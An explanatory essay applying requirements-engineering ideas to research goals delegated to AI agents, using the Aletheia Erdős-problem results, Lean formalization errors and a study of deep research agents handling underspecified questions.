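# Eliciting unstated requirements when open-ended research goals are delegated to AI agents

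## What requirements engineering does and how a research goal differs

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out what people need from a system, writing it down, settling disagreements about it and revising it as circumstances change. It became a separate field in the 1990s. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* recounts how, for years before that, people kept tracing late, overpriced and disappointing software back to poor requirements. The same problem now arises outside software, when people give open-ended research goals to AI agents, which are language models that plan and act through tools over many steps. A person who sets such a goal is in roughly the same position as a software customer, because they know, or half know, what they want but have said very little of it.

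Suppose a chemist asks a research agent to "find a cheaper catalyst for this reaction." "Cheaper" could mean per kilogram of catalyst or per tonne of product, and a catalyst that costs less per kilogram may cost more per tonne of product if it stops working after a week. The yield presumably must not fall, or not by much. The new catalyst has to work in the existing reactor with the feedstock the plant actually buys, including its traces of sulphur. It should not cause cancer or infringe a competitor's patent. The request also leaves out how much computing time and reagent the agent may use, whether it may run the synthesis robot overnight, and whether a computed prediction counts as a find or only a measured result does. The chemist would probably like to hear about near misses too. A colleague would take most of these requirements for granted, so the chemist did not state them.

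### From request to requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) distinguishes a requirement from the sentence used to express it, although in ordinary speech the chemist's sentence is the requirement. In their definitions, which the University of Waterloo's course glossary *Terminology* repeats, a requirement is a property that the customer wants the world to have. A domain assumption describes how the world is, whatever anyone builds. A specification also describes something wanted, but a builder can implement it directly. Zave has since said more bluntly that, for requirements, the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

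The three fit together in one condition:

D, S ⊢ R

One must be able to deduce the requirements R from the domain assumptions D and the specification S together. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E, for environment, instead of D and insists that the relation is entailment, meaning that R must follow with no further knowledge of the environment. If a reader has to add an assumption to deduce R, even one as seemingly obvious as the feed being clean, then D is incomplete.

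Jackson uses a lift as an example. Passengers require the car to stop at their floor, but the controller cannot detect the car's position directly. It can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. Given these two facts about the equipment, the specification "cut the motor when the sensor comes on" stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, even though it doesn't mention the car's position. If a weaker brake let the car coast 14 inches, the program would still meet its specification, but passengers would face a step of nearly six inches.

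In the catalyst example, R describes the plant: the product costs less to make, it is as pure as before, and nobody gets hurt. S describes what the agent can observe and do, which might be to search databases, compute reaction energies and return a candidate with a lower price and equal predicted activity. Satisfying S achieves R only if several assumptions hold: predicted activity matches measured activity, performance in a flask carries over to the reactor, the catalogue price holds when the plant orders by the tonne, and nothing in the feed poisons the candidate. The agent may rely on all of these assumptions even though the chemist didn't write them down.

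Sometimes no specification can satisfy a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lifts cannot detect who pressed which button, so no program can do this unless someone changes the equipment. An agent with a literature database and no laboratory has the same problem with the requirement "lasts a year in our reactor".

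### Verification and validation

The condition also separates verification from validation. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) defines verification as checking that the program meets S and that S, given D, delivers R. Validation means checking that the written R and D match the world, with no missing requirements or false assumptions.

Easterbrook uses an example from Jackson in which an aircraft should have reverse thrust available only while it is moving on the runway. The software cannot sense a runway, so the specification ties reverse thrust to pulses from wheel sensors, assuming that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa aircraft touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overshot the runway,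 crashed and caught fire, and two people died. Several factors contributed, and van Lamsweerde says only that the false assumption might have been the cause. Still, software built on such an assumption could pass every test written from its specification and fail in this way.

Easterbrook thinks verification could in principle be automated if the statements were precise enough, while validation always requires someone to judge what is true. Research on agents focuses more on checking. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted 355 papers on building agents by stage of development and found that testing had the largest share of contributions and requirements the smallest.

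Validation can be made systematic with what van Lamsweerde calls obstacle analysis, which negates an assumption and looks for conditions that would make the negation true. His example is a car whose handbrake releases when engine speed rises, on the assumption that this means the driver wants to leave. The analysis reveals that the air conditioning also raises engine speed, and does so often on hot days. Applying the same method to the assumption that nothing in the feed poisons the candidate quickly leads to the question of what is in the feed, which the chemist can probably answer in a minute.

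### What kind of thing is missing

Functional requirements concern what the result must do, such as converting one compound into another at a given rate. Non-functional requirements concern the qualities of the result or the way of reaching it, such as safety, cost, a report that others can follow, or leaving some reagent unused. The boundary is not sharp. Jackson counts response times as functional, along with any safety property that one can state precisely, and says people leave them out only because they are hard to formalise. He is much less sure about "easy to learn". His condition needs an R precise enough to deduce, so it does not easily fit a softgoal, which is a demand that can only be met to a sufficient degree.

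Customers sometimes have good reason to specify the method. In Easterbrook's example, a customer who has only Java programmers to maintain the software can reasonably insist on Java. Similarly, a chemist with one reactor may insist on a catalyst that fits it.

These requirements come from different stakeholders, meaning everyone the result affects or whose acceptance it needs. They include the plant manager, the safety officer, the purchasing department and people who live downwind. The chemist who made the request cannot speak for all of them and may not know what they would object to.

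A request can be ambiguous, like "cheaper", which has several possible readings, or it can leave a requirement out entirely, as with the sulphur. For *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) staged 34 interviews in which people described software they wanted, and collected 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous. Most of the ambiguities came from the analyst's own understanding of the domain, and comparatively few from vague terms or bad grammar. Asking about an ambiguity often brought out knowledge the customer had not mentioned, so the researchers came to regard ambiguity in an interview as a resource.

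The evidence is weak because one analyst, who was also an author, conducted all the interviews, and the paper states that it is not a rigorous empirical study. The approach also works only if the analyst notices the ambiguity. If a listener settles on the wrong reading without realizing it, nobody asks for clarification, as when an agent assumes "cheaper" means price per kilogram and starts working. A missing requirement is even harder to notice because there is no ambiguous word to ask about.

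### Who could state the requirement

The chemist could supply some of the missing information immediately if asked, but other parts are harder to put into words. A chemist may glance at a slurry and know that the batch has gone wrong without being able to say how they know. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell," a line that *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) uses as a motto. *Triggering Specialised Knowledge in the Software Development Process* quotes his earlier, stronger claim that our personal knowing of a thing is "unspecifiable".

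Requirements engineers use "tacit knowledge" more loosely, for anything the customer knows but does not tell the analyst. *Unknown knowns*, the abstract of a panel on the subject, gives four reasons this happens: people withhold knowledge for advantage, fail to see its value, try to express it and cannot, or do not realise they have it. Only the last two fit Polanyi's sense of the term. Leaving things unsaid is usually convenient. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that it spares people a great deal of tedium, provided they share an understanding of what they leave out. It is hard to know in advance how much of a chemist's understanding a language model shares.

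Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, sort requirements into a grid of knowns and unknowns. Sporsem and colleagues define the cells by what the user and the developer each know. For a research goal, what matters in practice is who could state the requirement.

| Cell | Who could state it | In the catalyst request |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | The chemist and the agent | The catalyst must work for this reaction and cost less |
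| Known unknowns | The chemist, once the agent asks; the agent can see the gap | The lowest acceptable yield |
| Unknown knowns | The chemist or a colleague, if something prompts them; the agent does not know to ask | The reactor has a hot spot that everyone at the plant allows for |
| Unknown unknowns | Nobody yet | A limit on a toxic breakdown product that no one has observed |

Elicitation, the work of drawing out requirements, uses several kinds of methods. In interviews, an analyst asks stakeholders what they need. In observation, the analyst watches them work and notes what they do but never mention. Goal models are diagrams that break an aim into smaller aims and show which people or machines must achieve them. Prototypes give people a rough version to react to. In negotiation, stakeholders with incompatible demands settle on requirements they can all accept.

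Sutcliffe and Sawyer think open-ended interview questions can uncover unknown knowns, and that observation can too, with luck. They see limited potential for workshops and prototypes to do the same, and no sure method for finding unknown unknowns. *U2F* (2025) proposes a team of language-model agents for finding unknown unknowns, and describes the existing creative methods as largely manual, expensive and dependent on expertise.

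Some evidence supports observing users. Sporsem and colleagues studied DNV, a company that certifies ships and was rebuilding the software its surveyors use. The developers had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and ran user tests every two or three months. The researchers then spent more than 80 hours following seven surveyors through storage tanks and up crane towers. They found that surveyors settled problems by phone, ignored the chat function the developers had designed for the purpose, and had described their work as tidier than it was. The study covered one company and did not measure whether the observations led to better software, but it shows how much can stay hidden even after developers have asked users carefully and often. An agent cannot follow a chemist round a plant, but it may be able to read laboratory notebooks and instrument logs, which is a more limited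 form of observation.

A language model can also guess unstated requirements. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 participants wrote 130 requirements for a programming environment, and GPT-4o reworded each one using some background on its writer. In 43% of evaluations, participants said the new version correctly added something they had not mentioned. They found factual or logical errors in 5%. Some of that 43% is probably persuasion rather than recall, since people may well accept a sensible suggestion they had never thought of. The model also had plenty of material to guess from, because programmers have been describing programming environments for decades.

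### When the product is a discovery

Nobody has seen an example of a discovery before it is made. In *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare*, Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2018) describe the closest case in these sources, a project on dementia. The team wanted software that would detect early signs of the disease from logs of a person's computer use. They planned to ask clinical and cognitive experts which behaviours signal decline and build the answers into the software. At the outset they saw no obvious unknown unknowns, because they knew who held the knowledge and lacked only the detail.

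The experts did not have this knowledge either. They agreed on some signs, such as opening a series of wrong folders before the right one, but no mature model connected such signs to early dementia. The first data then showed that people's behaviour varied more than either the experts or the analysts had foreseen. Nobody could say how many measures had to drift, or how far, before the system should raise an alarm, so the team had to try different settings and see what happened. They call this experimental requirements engineering, and they doubt that consulting more experts would have helped greatly.

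Prototypes seem to deserve more credit than the low ratings they got in 2013, at least where they are easy to make and test. Easterbrook had already argued that users who see an early version will think of new things to want, and by 2018 Sutcliffe and Sawyer were themselves recommending repeated prototypes for poorly understood domains. A prototype catalyst is harder to try out, because somebody has to make the material and test it.

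A research agent also makes many decisions alone. DNV's developers could contact a surveyor when a description puzzled them, and called that access "ground-breaking". An agent working overnight chooses a computed quantity to stand for activity, drops the candidates that score badly and decides when to stop. Each of these choices adds an assumption to D that no one has reviewed. Ge and colleagues note that agents' paths can vary from run to run, so the chemist may not be able to tell from one run what the agent will assume in the next. But if the agent asked permission for every choice, answering could become as much work for the chemist as doing the search.

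The result may also change what people want. Easterbrook observes that delivering a system changes the problem it was supposed to solve; most people did not know they needed a camera in their phone until they saw one. Suppose the agent is asked for a cheaper catalyst and finds one that is no cheaper but works at room temperature. It doesn't meet the request, so an agent that filters on price will discard it without mentioning it, though the chemist might have redesigned the whole process around it. There are also some goals that nobody could have stated in full at the start.

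AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, runs into the same gap. A reward function or a written instruction is an S, and what people want of the world is an R. A capable system can satisfy S to the letter without achieving R if the assumptions connecting them fail. Requirements engineering helps with this problem, but it helps less with ensuring that the system satisfies S, which D, S ⊢ R presupposes. A lift controller satisfies S because someone programmed it to, but whether a trained model pursues the objective that people gave it is a further assumption that somebody has to check.

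## Erdős problems solved as written but not as meant

A mathematical conjecture is about as precise as a research goal gets. Its terms have definitions, it involves no physical equipment or materials, and anyone with the right training can check a proposed proof line by line. If requirements went unstated only because people use vague words, conjectures would have almost no unstated requirements. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left enough conjectures to test this. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a public website since 2023, and in early 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems and classed 41% of them as solved.

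### What Aletheia solved

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia is built on the Gemini Deep Think model and has a verifier that checks draft proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose and filters out those that look wrong (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). It returned 212 possible solutions.

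A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problems concerned, made a quick first pass and cut the pool to 27 that deserved close attention. Specialists then went through those, and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new. The team could not give 12 of the 212 responses a definite grade, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. The grades for the other 200 were:

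| Grade | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. The other five seemed new, though the team's experts thought none would amount to a research paper.

About four in five of the correct proofs (50 of 63) answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. The share of faulty statements among all his problems is probably much lower, because a slip in the wording often makes a problem easier, and Aletheia could mostly solve only easy problems. A stronger agent working from the same website would solve more of the well-stated problems, so its ratio would be better even if it understood Erdős's intent no better.

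### Where the meaning got lost

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification (S) is the text that Aletheia received, and the requirement (R) is that the proof settle the question Erdős meant to ask. The 50 proofs satisfied S but missed R because S relied on three domain assumptions, each of which failed in at least one case: that the agent reads each term as the website defines it, that the website copied the problem correctly, and that Erdős wrote down what he meant.

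The first failed most often. Feng and colleagues give the example of convolution, which combines two functions f and g into a third. Additive convolution, evaluated at n, sums f(a)g(b) over the pairs with a + b = n, while Dirichlet convolution uses the pairs with ab = n. If f and g both equal 1 on every positive integer, the additive version gives 5 at n = 6 and the Dirichlet version gives 4. Both are standard, so "convolution" alone could mean either. Aletheia also confused strong and weak versions of a property that number theorists call completeness. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to the agent. Most of the misreadings therefore didn't involve tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since the missing knowledge was already written down on the site the problems came from.

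In other cases the website had miscopied a problem or left something out, and in a few, including Problem 75, Erdős himself had made the mistake. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours, and an independent set is a group of points with no lines between them. Erdős asked whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, such that for every ε > 0, every sufficiently large finite piece with n points contains an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points. Such a graph would be very hard to colour as a whole even though every finite piece of it looked easy to colour.

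Aletheia correctly answered yes by applying a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson had published in 2020. A second DeepMind model solved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about. But outside experts pointed out that the problem as worded on the website was not the intended one. The website had accurately copied a mistake from a 1995 paper. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in 1982 and in another 1995 paper.

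For the stronger version, Feng and colleagues print the corrected wording, which requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points as well as to need ℵ₁ colours. The second model's proof depends on a graph with more than ℵ₁ points, which Erdős's wording accidentally allowed. A reader would not have noticed this from the proof, because the problem it solved was a respectable one.

### Problem 728

A simpler failure occurred in problem 728, which asks about factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). As the website first gave it, the problem asked for whole numbers a, b and n such that

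a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, with a, b > εn and a + b > n + C log n

where ε is a small positive number and C is a positive constant. The interest lies in the gap a + b − n, and in how large it can be while the division still comes out exactly.

If a = n, the right-hand side becomes n! b!, the same as the left-hand side, so the left divides the right for every b. With n = 100 and b = 50, the gap is 50, while log 100 is only about 4.6. This solves the problem as written, but we learn nothing about factorials from it. Ruling out a = n would not be enough, since a = n + 1 and b = 2n + 1 also work for every n, with an even larger gap.

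Participants in the website's forum worked out the intended problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) states the theorem that eventually answered it, which has two conditions that the original lacked. Both a and b must be at most (1 − ε)n, which excludes the families above, and the gap must lie between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page in its collection of formal problem statements, notes that the website's version was trivial because it did not require a + b to differ from n by at most a multiple of log n.

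A specialist has a reason to expect that scale. Erdős had already proved that if a! b! divides n!, then a + b can exceed n by at most a constant times log n. The natural next question is presumably whether the extra factor (a + b − n)! lets a + b exceed n by more than any given multiple of log n, and someone who knows the earlier result would read Problem 728 that way almost automatically.

The first AI proof came before the forum had agreed on how to interpret the problem. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, one of the Aletheia study's authors, announced a computer-checked proof that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Forum participants agreed that it settled one version of the problem but decided it was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version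 participants now regarded as the real one, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a proof of that version. The mathematician Terence Tao described the outcome as a solution to the problem in the spirit that the website's community had reconstructed.

The final proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which makes the gap equal to k and puts a and b both close to n/2, where the trivial solutions are unavailable. The division then works exactly when the binomial coefficient C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m), which can be checked one prime at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For instance, 3 is 11 in binary, and adding it to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice.

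The proof therefore looks for an m that produces many carries in every relevant base and for which none of the numbers m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. A counting argument shows that, for large M, at least one whole number from M to 2M meets both conditions, with k as close to the chosen multiple of log n as the theorem needs.

### A checked proof of the wrong statement

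Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, then for practical purposes it is settled that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. This is verification in Easterbrook's sense. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem Erdős intended, which would be validation. Aristotle produced Lean proofs for Problem 728 on 4 and 6 January, and the first left the intended problem open.

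*LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for turning research papers into Lean proofs, cites the Aletheia figures and says that a complete Lean proof closes the gap they reveal. It would close most of that gap, since 137 of the 187 graded responses that fell short had faulty arguments, which Lean would have rejected. The other 50 contained sound proofs of the wrong statement, and Lean would have accepted a faithful translation of each. LeanMarathon reads the theorems it must prove from a separate file of target statements, so someone has to get those statements right before the system starts.

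Translation into Lean also adds conventions. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 equals 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 formal statements, gives the example of a definition that requires every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has coefficients above its degree, all equal to 0, so no polynomial fits. Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 statements that did not match what was meant. They traced 252 of the errors to the translation, 23 to conventions that the source had left implicit and 16 to the source itself, such as the author's mathematical error in problem 728. Translation errors, like Erdős's own, can let a prover solve a problem as written but not as meant. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 through a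 mistake in the formal statement.

Still, formalizing a problem can reveal what its author left unsaid, much as Ferrari and colleagues found that ambiguity in an interview could. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are (k−2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. People who tried to write this in Lean found that it needed several more hypotheses. One is that no such prime power divides every value of f, since otherwise the answer is trivially no. A human reader skips over cases like that without noticing, but the contributors had to decide about them to write the problem in Lean. Bloom's website then changed its wording.

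### Finding the missing assumptions beforehand

The easiest remedy is to compile a glossary before the agent starts, listing the technical terms in the problem and how the source defines each one. The prompt then includes these definitions, along with conventions that aren't tied to a particular term, such as whether 0 counts as a natural number or whether a claim about n covers every n or only large ones. One statement in Formal Conjectures had to be corrected because the source meant "for sufficiently large N" but did not say so. The agent restates the problem with each term replaced by its definition, and a person compares the result with the original.

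If Feng and colleagues' diagnosis is right, this should have prevented most of the misreadings, but they made the diagnosis afterwards and without an experiment. An agent can also misuse a glossary. *AIProver* (2026) describes another system for putting research mathematics into Lean, in which the agent is given a short gloss for each notion. According to the agent's prompt, most failures come from three mistakes, including formalizing the gloss instead of the notion it was meant to identify.

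A search for trivial solutions would have helped with Erdős Problem 728, whereas a glossary would not, because every word was clear. Such a search is van Lamsweerde's obstacle analysis applied to a conjecture. The agent gets limited resources and tries to prove or disprove the statement with as little work as possible. It sets variables equal to each other, to zero or to something enormous, and tries empty sets and other degenerate objects. If an attempt succeeds, the agent reports what the wording allowed it to do and asks whether the person who set the problem meant to allow it. That person adds a condition, and the agent tries again. For 728, the agent finds a = n in the first round. If the added condition is only that neither a nor b may equal n, the agent finds a = n + 1 and b = 2n + 1 in the second round, which shows that the problem needs an upper limit on both.

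Formal Conjectures now does something similar routinely. Its maintainers run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on new submissions, and regularly use provers to try to prove or disprove statements already in the collection. People who inspect the results mostly find faulty statements rather than discoveries. Contributors must also include tests with new definitions, in the form of simple facts that should hold, and the collection contains 2,144 of these tests. A test that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition.

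An easy solution is a reason to ask whether a problem was written as meant, but it doesn't prove that the problem was misstated. Aletheia resolved problem 397 with a simple counterexample, and that did answer the intended question. Looking for easy solutions also misses errors in the statement that still leave a hard problem, as in problem 75.

For those, somebody has to compare rival readings by going back to every place where the author stated the problem, writing out each version in full, working out what is already known about each, and asking people in the field which one they would care about. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), a discussion among Lean users about an earlier success by Aristotle, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement before anybody got excited. Bloom replied that the proof was correct,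 but that Erdős had posed two versions of problem 124 and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof apparently did not address the harder version, which was in the original paper.

Sometimes different readings of a problem have different answers. Part of problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never settles on one value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use upper and lower densities. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that an AI agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Erdős wrote only "density", so whether the agent solved the problem depends on which kind he meant.

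Comparing readings of a problem takes expert time, with no obvious way to avoid it. Feng and colleagues found the last stage of their project the longest and most arduous. In it, they checked whether each proof addressed the intended problem and whether it had already been published. Their count of meaningful solutions fell substantially during that stage.

### What later collections do

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, specifies the intended questions before agents attempt them. Bloom chose the problems. When a problem contained several candidate questions, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. The benchmark takes 50 of its formal statements from Formal Conjectures. AI tools drafted the other 18, and Bloom checked each of them against the original problem. A program called Comparator accepts a proof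 only if its statement is identical to the approved copy. This stops an agent from substituting an easier statement, but it doesn't detect errors in the approved copy.

Other projects reduce the risk by choosing or screening their problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on conjectures about integer sequences, partly because these involve only whole numbers and elementary operations rather than long chains of library definitions. Their statements therefore depend on fewer unstated assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) audits existing Lean benchmarks by having a language model look for one kind of defect at a time. One category covers problems whose ordinary-language text is itself ambiguous, incomplete or false, and the model can flag doubtful cases for review.

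These precautions help, but errors get through. An audit of 100 statements from the first frozen test set of Formal Conjectures found that 14 did not faithfully express their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker statements are the dangerous ones, because a proof of one could pass for a real result. The paper treats 14% as a lower bound. The maintainers therefore still check any successful proof of an open conjecture by hand to see whether it settles the intended problem.

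That may become difficult as the number of proofs grows. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Provers now produce results faster than specialists can read them, so it makes sense for specialists to spend their time on the statements, which are far shorter than the proofs and need checking only once.

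Even so, Erdős problems are an easy case. Erdős had a definite question in mind, and although nobody can ask him now, he left evidence. He often stated the same problem in several papers, as he did with problem 75, and he worked in a field whose members broadly agree on what would make an answer trivial. Bloom could usually pick the hardest reading of a doubtful problem and expect other mathematicians to accept the choice. Still, when he suggested that Erdős might have miswritten problem 124 in his later collections, he called the idea "pure speculation". By contrast, someone who asks an agent to research a broad topic has usually published no earlier version of the request, and may not yet have decided between its possible readings.

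## Deep research agents given incomplete questions

A deep research agent searches the web and the scientific literature over many steps and writes a long report with citations. People often use one because they do not know a subject well, which also makes it hard to say exactly what they want to find out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested what such agents do with incomplete questions. Their framework, UNDERSPEC-DR, removes details from well-specified research questions and compares the reports an agent writes with and without those details.

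### What researchers leave out

To learn which details people omit, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. The junior researchers asked DR Tulu, an openly available research agent, questions from their own work. When an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the question until they were satisfied with the answer.

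This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries, and in 176 of them the final query contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope (the time, place, population or field in question), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison. About one in five lacked more than one kind of information. The data came from only three people, who shared just the conversations in which the first answer had failed, so the percentages may not hold for research questions in general.

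The team then removed the same three kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, first one kind at a time and then all together. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote the questions, and two team members checked the results. For example, a question about how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans* became a question about the trapping nets of "a fungus". To test whether the rewrites resembled real incomplete queries, the team applied the same procedure to the junior researchers' final queries and asked another model to distinguish the results from the first queries people had actually typed. The model chose correctly 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, little better than guessing.

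### Well-cited answers to a different question

Wen and colleagues tested three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi-DR, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. The first two are fairly small models trained specifically for deep research. A judge model scored each report from 0 to 1 on how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question, even when the agent had seen only the incomplete one. Removing all three kinds of information lowered the average score for every agent on every benchmark:

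| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.84 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |

Removing only the scope from questions lowered scores significantly in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, as did removing only the terminology. Removing only the preferences had a significant effect in four. This may be partly because fewer questions contained preferences, and because scoring an answer against a list of points it should cover doesn't necessarily reward the format the reader wanted.

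Some of this loss was unavoidable. Nobody could tell from the words "a fungus" which fungus the user had in mind, so any agent that didn't ask would have lost points on that question. The scores are a better measure of how much the missing words mattered than of how skilfully the agents guessed.

The loss also depended on whether the agent's default reading matched the user's. One question asked about the advantages and risks of nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But when a question about methotrexate lost the words limiting it to moderate-to-severe eczema, the report still discussed severe cases and kept its full score. A report on improving zeolite with sodium hydroxide scored higher after those terms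 were replaced in the question with "a mineral adsorbent" and "a base".

A user who checked the citations would probably not have noticed a problem, because the cited documents can support a report's claims even when the report is about the wrong patients. On the two benchmarks that allowed the comparison, about 50% of the documents DR Tulu cited supported the claims attached to them, whether or not the question was complete. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 71% with complete questions and 69% with the most incomplete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

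Incomplete questions also changed how the agents searched. Wen and colleagues traced the words in each search query to the user's question, earlier searches or documents the agent had already retrieved. Words found in none of these probably came from the model's training. When questions were incomplete, fewer words came from the user and, in most comparisons, more came from training. When all three kinds of information were missing, the agents switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They also retrieved more new documents but took no more search terms from them, and two of the agents took fewer.

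More searching may not help, because what the user meant is usually not on the web. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, a benchmark from Tencent and Tsinghua University in which agents meet ambiguities partway through a chain of searches. Repeated searching often did worse on it than guessing. An agent that settles on the wrong person or company early can do every later search competently and still get the wrong answer.

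### Unaware, assume or ask

The agents could have told the user that something was missing. Wen and colleagues sorted responses to incomplete questions into three groups. In "unaware" responses, the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. In "assume" responses, it mentioned the gap, stated an assumption and carried on. In "ask" responses, it put a question to the user instead of writing the report. On ResearchQA, with all three kinds of information removed, the split was:

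| Agent | Unaware | Assume | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 87.2% | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 74.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% |
| Tongyi-DR | 92.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

Stated assumptions were more common on DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu included one in about half of its responses to the most incomplete questions. But in three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more points than reports whose agents had not noticed that anything was missing.

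This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse, because agents probably notice a gap more often when it is large, and a large gap lowers the score more whatever they do next. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can see at once why the report is off target. But the user sees the assumption only after the agent has done all the work, and then has to rewrite the question and wait for another report. If the agent had stated the assumption before its first search, the user could have corrected it in a few seconds.

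The experiment cannot show how much asking would have helped, because nobody answered the agents' questions. It also did not include closed commercial research systems, which do not reveal their searches and may handle incomplete questions differently.

### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes some of the user's time and attention. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule that decision theorists developed in the 1960s, which is to ask a question if the expected gain from the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

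The agent starts with a set of probabilities, b, for the things the user might want. V(b) is the expected value of the best action it could take on those probabilities. If the user gives answer y to question q, the probabilities change to b_y and the best action may change too. The value of the question is the average value after an answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the value of acting now:

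VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest value as long as that value exceeds the cost, c.

Suppose an agent gets the tranexamic acid question without the tonsillectomy, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the user means coughing up blood, a 30% chance that they mean bleeding after a tonsillectomy and a 20% chance that they mean nosebleeds. A report on the right condition is worth 10 points to the user and a report on the wrong one is worth 2. If the agent writes without asking, its best choice is a report on coughing up blood, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. If it first asks which condition the user means, the report will be worth 10. Asking therefore adds 4 points, and if the interruption subtracts 1, the agent should ask.

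A narrower question is worth less. Suppose the agent asks only whether the bleeding follows a tonsillectomy. The user has a 30% chance of saying yes, in which case the report is worth 10 points. If the user says no, the chance of coughing up blood rises to 5/7, and the best report has an expected value of about 7.7. The average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7.7, or about 8.4, so the question is worth 2.4 points. Asking whether the user would like a table might not be worthwhile. If the wrong format lowers the report's value by 1 point and the agent has no idea which format the user prefers, asking gains half a point, which is less than the 1 point deducted for asking.

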